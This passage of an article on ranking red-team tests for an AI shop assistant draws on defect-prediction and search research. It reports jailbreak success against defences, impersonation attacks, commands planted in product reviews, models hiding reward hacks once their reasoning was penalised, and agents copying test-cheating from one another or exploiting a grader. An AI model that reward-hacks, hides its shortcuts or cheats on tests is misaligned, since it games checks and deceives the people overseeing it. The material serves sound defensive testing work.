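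A team with no record of past failures can catch up quickly. When Thompson sampling started with no past rates and learned only from the requests it had already processed, it succeeded on the first attempt 40% of the time on GPT-5.2, compared with 43% when it started with the record. The gap was wider within five attempts, at 64% compared with 78%. In a long series of tests, keeping careful results from the first request may help nearly as much as inheriting someone else's.

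### A harder target or a worse ranking?

The researchers then added defences to GPT-5.2 and reused the old record. One defence was a filter, a separate model that labelled messages as safe or unsafe. Another tried to work out the real request behind a disguised one, and a third checked whether an attack still worked when the prompt changed slightly. The table compares the fixed order with the best adaptive one. In the adaptive order, a language model ranks the attacks for each request from their descriptions and past rates, and results from earlier requests adjust its ranking.

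| Defence | First attempt, fixed | First attempt, adaptive | Within five, fixed | Within five, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 44% | 77% | 79.8% |
| Working out the real request | 12% | 39% | 62% | 67% |
| Changing the prompt slightly | 27% | 27.6% | 51% | 55% |
| Filter | 3% | 14% | 19% | 34.6% |

With the filter in place, success within five attempts fell from 77% to 19%. Part of that drop comes from a harder target rather than a worse ranking. A filter that stopped four out of every five successful attacks, whatever the method, would cut the success rates of two methods from 60% and 30% to 12% and 6%. The team would find far fewer jailbreaks even though its ranking of the methods was still correct.

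The filter also changed which methods worked best. The method with the best past record dropped out of the top ten, and the seventh-ranked method became the most effective. Since the adaptive order reached 34.6%, at least 15.6 points of the 58-point fall came from trying attacks in the wrong order. The remaining 42.4 points could have been lost because the target was harder or because none of the methods found a better order.

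The two effects are easier to tell apart with the other defences. When the defence worked out the real request, the adaptive order more than tripled first-attempt success, so the old ranking had put the wrong methods at the top. When the defence changed the prompt slightly, adapting the order made almost no difference to first-attempt success. That defence seems to have made GPT-5.2 harder to break without much changing which methods should go first.

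If the shop adds a filter and its team's success rate drops by half, the team should keep its record at least until it has checked whether the attacks that used to work best still succeed more often than the others.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

We can't use a record of past failures to rank failures that have never happened. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts such failures from near misses. A request that a model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 looks safe in a single test but still has a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer. The paper calls this chance the request's elicitation probability.

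A larger set of requests will usually contain a riskier one. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability of failure tends to grow regularly enough to extend the trend beyond the test set. Suppose the riskiest of 100 messages to the shop has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a wrong refund, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. These chances are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the exponent has shrunk to three-quarters of its size. Jones and colleagues assume that it will shrink by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in messages. For 10,000 messages the exponent would be −2.25, a chance of 1 in 178, and for 100,000 it would be about −1.69, or 1 in 49. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten riskiest requests in the test set instead of to two points.

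This can change which type of request a team should worry about. Suppose the exponent for staff impersonation starts at 2 and shrinks by only 5% at each step:

| Number of messages | Riskiest message from a supposed manager | Riskiest message from a persistent customer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 79 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 52 | 1 in 49 |

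After 1,000 test messages of each type, impersonation looks more than ten times as dangerous as persistence. By 100,000 messages, the two look about equally dangerous, which a plain count of failures in the small test would not have predicted.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. Their forecasts of the riskiest request came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecasts underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that worked from the average request.

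They also tested whether the forecasts could help a red team decide how to spend its budget. The team could generate attacks with a cheap model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they assumed cost 10 to 100 times as much. In 223 settings, the forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time. Always picking the option that was more often right would have scored 54%, and a coin toss 50%. The forecasts therefore made about 20 more correct choices than the 54% baseline, a small gain for the extra work. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, so they were more reliable when the choice mattered most.

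As in the scheduling study, the choice was between ways of attacking a system rather than between its parts. The method also assumes that future requests will resemble the test requests, and Jones and colleagues didn't test it on attackers who change tactics when something fails. Because each forecast depends on only ten requests, a different test set can give a different answer. Measuring the probabilities can also take a lot of sampling. One experiment needed at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests, or a million in all.

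#### Replaying real conversations

A company with many users can also take test requests from their conversations. Before releasing a model, OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the new model write another. It then uses automated checks to look for new kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and count the known kinds. After the release, OpenAI runs the same checks on users' conversations with the new model to see whether the earlier results were accurate forecasts.

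The shop could replay old messages as it would to measure prediction churn, but count failures instead of differences. It could then catch a weakness that the old and new versions share, provided its checks can detect the failure.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that OpenAI tried the method on four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI fixed its forecasts before looking at any real usage. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI's paper on the method, describes one new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT during the period, "calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1. An automated audit of the replayed conversations would have revealed it before release, but a single new failure is little evidence of how many the method would miss in general.

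The paper also found that rates of misbehaviour could vary substantially while the same model was in use. A model can therefore fail more often without changing, because people have started asking it for different things. The paper's results suggest that the most recent conversations may give the best forecasts.

### Records show where people looked

Suppose the shop's team has found 10 failures in 200 attempts on refunds and one failure in 10 attempts on address changes. Refunds have more failures, but address changes have the higher failure rate, at 10% against 5%. But one failure in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 45%, so the team doesn't yet know which is worse. A type of request with no recorded failures may be no better, since even 50 attempts without a failure are compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%.

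The bias can grow if the team uses the record to choose where to test next. For example, two types of request might both fail 5% of the time. The team happens to find a failure in one on the first morning, moves all its testing there and finds ten more by the end of the week. The record now shows eleven failures for that type and none for the other, although both are equally likely to fail. Thompson sampling's random draws reduce this problem, and a team can also choose some of its tests at random.

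User reports also miss some failures. OpenAI uses automated judges to find conversations in which the user's mood worsens, then checks whether the model caused it. These conversations are roughly twice as likely to contain problems, so mood can help find failures that nobody reported. This would work when the assistant has misled an honest customer, but it would probably miss a fraudster who has just received 90 pounds for a 10-pound kettle, because the fraudster is unlikely to sound disappointed.

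Old conversations can also be unrepresentative of current use. OpenAI has tried replaying public chats that users volunteered for research, but cautions that these may underrepresent sensitive uses and that people's use of AI has shifted since. The shop would face a similar problem if it tested its assistant on chats from before the assistant could pay refunds.

A new ability can cause failures with no history. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. During limited use inside the company, it failed in ways that existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. The company then built new tests from those failures, so a record of them was useful for the next round of testing, though it couldn't have directed the first.

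### Repairs change the odds

A repair can make an old failure a poor guide to the next one. If the shop blocks every message containing "I'm the manager", the team's most successful attack stops working, but its many past successes stay in the record. "I'm calling from head office" may still work as well as ever, so after the repair it makes sense to shift attention from the blocked wording to similar wordings.

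Repairs can also make failures harder to see. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Open discussion of reward hacking fell by 61%, but the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

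Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that was not part of any production model. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty made the model stop discussing them in the first run.

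Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, a rise of 26%. Someone who found shortcuts by reading the reasoning would have caught 89 at the start and 80 at the end. Their record would show a fall of about 10%, while silent shortcuts had quadrupled from 11 to 46. A team that ranked its tests by this record would give shortcuts lower priority even though they had become more common.

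The shop would make the same mistake if it trained its assistant to stop writing "I'll make an exception" in its logs and then searched the logs for that phrase. Comparing each refund with the price of the order is safer because that check doesn't depend on what the assistant writes about its decision.

### Failures that spread between agents

When several AI agents share their work, a failure by one may make the others more likely to fail. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, so agents could pass it only by cheating, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected. Vaid instructed the agents not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete.

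In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted a single cheater in each. Each agent could see six neighbours' code from the previous round. On the first problem, 44% of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

A difference between neighbours doesn't prove that one influenced another, since cheating also became more common over time. Vaid's smaller experiments make influence the more likely explanation, because they changed only what the agents saw. Adding one accepted cheat to a shared record of teammates' work raised cheating from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, and from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in the networks. Closeness to a known failure is therefore a promising way for a red team to choose its next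 target. If one of the shop's agents approves a bad refund, the team should next test the agents that read its case notes.

The pattern has also appeared without a planted cheater. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that Google DeepMind gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. 14% of the agents cheated, and a quarter reported the cheating.

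Catching a failure may not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer that Vaid added rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. So if the shop's staff mark a bad refund as "rejected" but leave it in notes that other agents read, those agents may still copy it. Warnings from honest agents in the networks worked better, holding cheating after three rounds to 12% instead of 30%.

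Cheating could also carry over to a new task. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though that problem's shared record was empty. The rate was 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect disappeared without the earlier conversation. A tester who starts a new chat for every attempt could easily miss this effect.

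The effect depends heavily on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. On the second problem that Vaid gave the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The shop's team can check whether its own agents behave this way by adding an approved but improper refund to a test copy of the agents' shared notes, then sending each agent a similar request.

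## How could a team combine these signals and check that the ranking works?

The shop's team now has churn for its code, prediction churn for each type of request, a record of successful attacks, and a list of the harms it most wants to prevent. The procedure described here for combining these signals is inferred from research on software testing, searches for lost objects and tax audits, and is not an established method.

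The team lists its test units layer by layer and chooses a suitable signal for each. It estimates how likely each unit is to contain a serious failure, how much harm the failure would do and how many hours a proper test would take. It ranks the units, tests them from the top, and revises its estimates as results come in. The figures in this table are invented.

| Test unit | Signal | Likelihood | Harm | Hours | Score |
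|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund requests from supposed managers | Past attacks | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Refund disputes since the model update | Prediction churn | 0.2 | 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Commands planted in product reviews | Exposure to outsiders | 0.1 | 40 | 16 | 0.25 |
| Refund tool, unchanged for a year | Exposure to outsiders | 0.05 | 40 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Log formatter, rewritten last week | Churn | 0.4 | 1 | 4 | 0.1 |

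The team needs to score harm on the same scale for every unit. Here, a score of 40 means the managers would accept 40 garbled logs to avoid one fault in the refund tool. Each entry in the ranking should also name a first attack to try, since Google's developers ignored a ranking that didn't suggest any action.

Old records can help a team turn a churn figure into a probability. If 8 of the 20 most heavily edited components in earlier releases had faults, 0.4 is a reasonable first guess for the probability of a fault in a component that programmers have just rewritten. Using a probability from another study is riskier. For example, De Rosa and Liguori trained their models on roughly equal numbers of escaped and caught faults, so the models' scores would probably be too high for a project where few faults escape.

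Ranking small units wastes less effort. *Predicting Defective Lines Using a Model-Agnostic Technique* (2020) found that 97% to 99% of the lines in a defective file can be clean, and Stuckman found that prediction was more efficient when he split each change by file. "Refunds" is probably too broad a unit for the shop. But if the team divides its list too finely, most units will have no past failures to learn from.

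### Likelihood times harm, divided by hours

The scores in the table come from a simple rule:

```
score = likelihood × harm / hours
```

The log formatter scores 0.4 × 1 / 4 = 0.1, and the refund tool scores 0.05 × 40 / 10 = 0.2. The refund tool goes first, although it is only one-eighth as likely to have a fault and takes more than twice as long to test.

Optimal search theory has a similar rule. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) describes a search for an object hidden in one of several boxes that take different times to search. If searching the right box always reveals the object, the fastest search on average ranks each box by its probability of holding the object divided by its search time, and opens the highest first. This is equivalent to Smith's Rule for finding the best order for jobs of different importance.

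Comparing the two testing orders shows why dividing expected harm by testing hours works. The expected harm is 0.05 × 40 = 2 points for the refund tool and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 points for the formatter. If the team tests the refund tool first, the 2 points remain for 10 hours and the 0.4 points for 14 hours, a total of 25.6 point-hours. If it tests the formatter first, the total is 29.6. The rule can fail near the end of a time budget, because a team with six hours left can finish testing the formatter but not the refund tool.

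The order also depends heavily on the guesses:

| Change to one guess | Refund tool | Log formatter | Goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.2 | 0.1 | Refund tool |
| Likelihood of a refund fault is 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.1 | Log formatter |
| Harm from a refund fault is 15 | 0.075 | 0.1 | Log formatter |
| Testing the refund tool takes 25 hours | 0.08 | 0.1 | Log formatter |
| Testing the formatter takes 1.5 hours | 0.2 | 0.27 | Log formatter |

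Small errors can combine to have the same effect. If all six guesses are wrong by just over 12%, each in the direction that hurts the refund tool, the two scores are equal. Hardly anyone could tell a 5% chance of a fault from a 2% chance, so the team should treat scores this close as a tie. The tenfold gap between supposed managers and the log formatter is more reliable.

### When the guesses are wrong

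People who search for lost ships and aircraft also have to plan around guesses. Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, shows that the best plan according to a searcher's own beliefs can do worse in reality than another plan. Suppose an object is in the first of two places, and the searcher gives that place a two-thirds chance. With two units of effort, Hong's formulas give these results:

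| Plan | Chance of success, by the searcher's estimate | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| Best according to the searcher's beliefs | 65% | 74% |
| More effort in the first place | 63% | 82% |

A searcher who doesn't know where the object is has no reason to choose the second plan. Hong concludes that no method can guarantee such a searcher the best true chance of finding the object.

Hong also shows that when experts disagree, making a separate plan from each expert's guesses and dividing the effort between the plans can work better than the common practice of averaging the guesses into one plan. The shop's team could try this if its security engineer and its customer-service manager produce very different rankings. Hong also proves that a plan based on poor guesses will almost certainly succeed if the search goes on long enough, provided that the searcher hasn't ruled out the true location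 and that enough effort there would find the object. The team should therefore avoid giving any unit a likelihood of zero, because it would never test that unit and so never discover the mistake.

#### After a test finds nothing

A clean result should lower a unit's likelihood, but by how much depends on how good the test is. If *p* is the likelihood before the test and *q* is the chance that the test would find a fault that was there, then:

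```
new likelihood = p × (1 − q) / (1 − p × q)
```

If the ten-hour refund test would catch 80% of faults, a clean result reduces the likelihood of a fault from 5% to about 1%. Another test like it would score only 0.04, so the team should move on. If the test would catch only 20% of faults, the likelihood falls to 4%. Many tests of a language model are probably closer to the second case, since an assistant that fails once in 200 attempts will usually pass a short test.

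For attack methods, the team can update its record with Thompson sampling, as in the scheduling study.

### Testing the ranking on later releases

The team can check a ranking against old records before running any new tests. In walk-forward validation, a team with records from five releases would build the ranking from the first release and see how well it predicts failures in the second, then build it from the first two and test it on the third, and so on. Each ranking must use only what the team knew at the time, so a complaint from June can't contribute to a score for March.

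Many researchers instead use cross-validation, which divides the data at random and lets a model learn from later releases to predict earlier ones. In *On the Need of Preserving Order of Data*, Falessi, Huang and colleagues (2018) reviewed 51 defect prediction studies and found that only six kept the data in time order. They then used three validation methods to choose among nine prediction models for each of 14 projects. The models they chose using walk-forward validation were more accurate on average than those they chose using the other two methods. Walk-forward validation still tended to overestimate how well a model would do, but by less than the others.

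One likely reason is that fault rates change over time. They differed significantly between the first and second halves of 12 of the 14 projects. The share of faulty components rose from 29% to 92% in one project and fell from 27% to 7% in another. A model trained on the first half would have given a badly wrong estimate of how many components to flag in the second.

Shin and colleagues saw sudden drops in accuracy in two groups of Firefox releases. One drop came when the number of vulnerable files jumped after a quiet period, and the researchers couldn't explain the other. Cross-validation would have hidden both. An AI team should expect similar drops when its supplier replaces the model, so it should treat a new model as a new release even if the team hasn't changed its own code.

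It also helps to leave a gap between the records used to build the ranking and those used to test it, because faults take time to discover. In *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction*, Fu and Menzies (2017) trained their models on two months of code changes, skipped two months, and tested on the next two.

### Counting hours as well as units

A ranking can look good because its top units are large. Shin and colleagues reported that the Firefox complexity models reduced the number of files to inspect by 61% to 72%, but reduced the amount of code to read by at most 7%.

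Researchers often measure a ranking's recall at 20% of effort. They go down the ranking until they have used 20% of the total effort, then calculate the share of all faulty units they have found. *Improving classifier-based effort-aware software defect prediction by reducing ranking errors* (2024) calls this the most practical measure of its kind. Researchers usually measure effort in lines of code, as in *Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing* (2025), but a red team should measure it in hours. Fu and Menzies note that there is nothing special about 20%, so a team that has time for 10% of the work should measure recall at 10%.

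*Revisiting Heterogeneous Defect Prediction* (2019) gives an example with 2,000 modules, of which 40 are defective. With 20% of the effort, a developer inspects 600 modules and finds 10 of the defective ones, so recall is 25%. A random order would find about 20% for the same effort, so the ranking has a lift of 1.25. But the ranking saves effort only because it favours small modules. The developer has inspected 30% of the modules, so the lift counted by modules is 0.83, which is worse than random selection.

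#### Simple rankings to beat

A complicated ranking should do better than a random order, an order based on size alone, and an expert's list. Sorting by size can be hard to improve on. Yang and colleagues reported that simple sorting often found more bugs for the same effort than models trained on past bugs. When Fu and Menzies repeated the work on six open-source projects, checking changes to the shortest files first found 43% of the changes that introduced bugs with 20% of the effort, compared with 32% for a regression designed to account for effort.

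However, about half of Yang and colleagues' 12 simple rankings did worse than the best trained model on any given project, and nobody could tell which ones in advance. Fu and Menzies therefore used earlier data to choose one simple ranking for each project. The chosen rankings found 42% of the bug-introducing changes, but only 19% of the changes they flagged had introduced bugs, compared with 46% for the most precise trained model. A team that can tolerate false alarms could start by checking which single signal worked best on its past releases.

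Types of request can't be measured in lines of code, so the shop's team could sort them by hours of testing, shortest first, or by the number of messages of each type. For the expert's list, an experienced tester should write down the top 20 units before seeing any scores. Meta's comparison suggests that the expert's list may do worse than the scores, but the team can check this with little effort.

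All the lists need the same budget and the same definition of failure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of attack success rates compare unlike things. Suppose every unit fails on 2% of attempts. If the team makes 50 attempts on each ranked unit and 10 on each random one, it will find a failure in about 64% of the ranked units and 18% of the random ones. The ranking would appear to have a lift of 3.5 even though it has no value.

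### Why some tests should be random

A team that always follows its ranking learns very little about the units at the bottom. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar problem in a model where a police officer visits one of two areas each day and favours whichever has produced more discoveries so far. The paper proves that if a visit uncovers crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, the officer eventually spends almost every day in the second.

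Reports from residents help because they don't depend on where the officer goes. If reports and discoveries get equal weight, the officer goes to the first area on about 46% of days under Ensign and colleagues' formula, close to the 48% that the area's share of the crime would justify. This result assumes that residents report crime in proportion to how much there is, but the shop's customers will rarely report a refund that is too large.

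The IRS, the US tax agency, uses random selection for this reason. It audits some returns because they look suspicious and about 15,000 a year at random, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). One of its main models for picking suspicious returns is trained only on the random audits. In the paper's simulations on past audits, always choosing the most suspicious returns raised plenty of money but gave a badly biased estimate of total unpaid tax. Including even a small share of random audits greatly reduced the bias.

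A team can also give each unit a known chance of selection and use that chance to weight the results. Suppose the shop's team gives each of its top 20 units an 80% chance of being tested and each of the other 80 a 10% chance. It finds four failing units in the top group and one in the rest. Dividing each count by the chance of selection gives an estimate of 4 / 0.8 = 5 failing units in the top group and 1 / 0.1 = 10 in the rest. From the raw counts alone, the team might have concluded that most failing units were in the top group. The estimate of 10 is very uncertain, though, because it depends on a single failure.

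An unpredictable order also helps when an attacker can choose where to hide something. Suppose an attacker will plant a command either in the product reviews, which take four hours to check, or in the order notes, which take one. If the team always checks the notes first, an attacker who knows this will use the reviews, and the team will need five hours to find the command. Lidbetter describes a better strategy, in which the team picks its starting place at random, with each place's probability proportional to its search time. If the team starts with the reviews 80% of the time, it needs 4.2 hours on average, wherever the command is.

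### How many tests would settle it?

Suppose the team has time for 100 tests, each on a different unit and with the same effort. It first draws 20 units at random from its whole list, then takes the 80 highest-ranked units from those that remain. It finds 12 failures in the 80 ranked tests (15%) and one in the 20 random tests (5%), so the failure rate in the ranked tests is three times as high.

A useless ranking would produce a result at least this good about one time in five (one-sided exact test, p ≈ 0.21). If the ranking were useless, the 13 failures would be scattered at random across the 100 tests. There would be a 4.4% chance that none landed among the 20 random tests and a 16.9% chance that exactly one did. A rough 95% interval for the true ratio runs from 0.4 to 22, so the ranking could be excellent or worse than random.

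More tests at the same rates would give stronger evidence:

| Total tests | Ranked failures | Random failures | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 of 80 | 1 of 20 | 0.21 |
| 200 | 24 of 160 | 2 of 40 | 0.07 |
| 300 | 36 of 240 | 3 of 60 | 0.025 |

The team can't count on getting exactly these results, though, even if the true rates are 15% and 5%. To have an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05, it would need about 425 tests with the same 80:20 split. With an equal split it would need only about 260, because the random group would be larger, but about 10% of the tests would find failures instead of 13%. If the ranking finds failures only 1.5 times as often as random selection (15% against 10%), the team would need nearly 1,200 tests even with an equal split.

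Most teams can't run that many tests in one round, but they can combine several rounds if they keep the same method and decide on the total number of tests in advance. A team that checks the p-value every Friday and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 will approve a useless ranking more than 5% of the time. Small evaluations of language models give wide intervals and unreliable comparisons, according to earlier work cited in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026).

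A p-value of 0.21 isn't a reason to abandon the ranking either. If the scores take an afternoon to calculate, the team loses little by using them while it collects more evidence, as long as it keeps running the random tests.

### Signs that a ranking is failing

Long before it has 260 results, the team can look for warning signs, such as every failure turning up in an area it already knew about. The failures may all be there, but the past-fault record may also be outweighing the other signals in the ranking. To check, the team can rank the units again without that record and test a few that rise sharply.

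Another sign is that random tests find failures as often as ranked ones. After 20 random tests, this could easily be luck. If it continues for several rounds, the team should check each signal separately, because a useful signal may be combined with a useless one. Ranked and random tests will also find failures equally often if nearly everything fails, as in the agent competition.

Incidents in low-ranked units are harder to interpret. The team repairs the faults it finds near the top of the list, so later incidents will tend to come from further down even if the ranking was good. Comparing the incidents with the original estimates is a better check. If the team estimated a 5% likelihood of failure for each of 30 units, it should expect one or two to fail. If six do, the estimates were probably much too low, and the team should find out what the six have in common before it ranks anything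 else.
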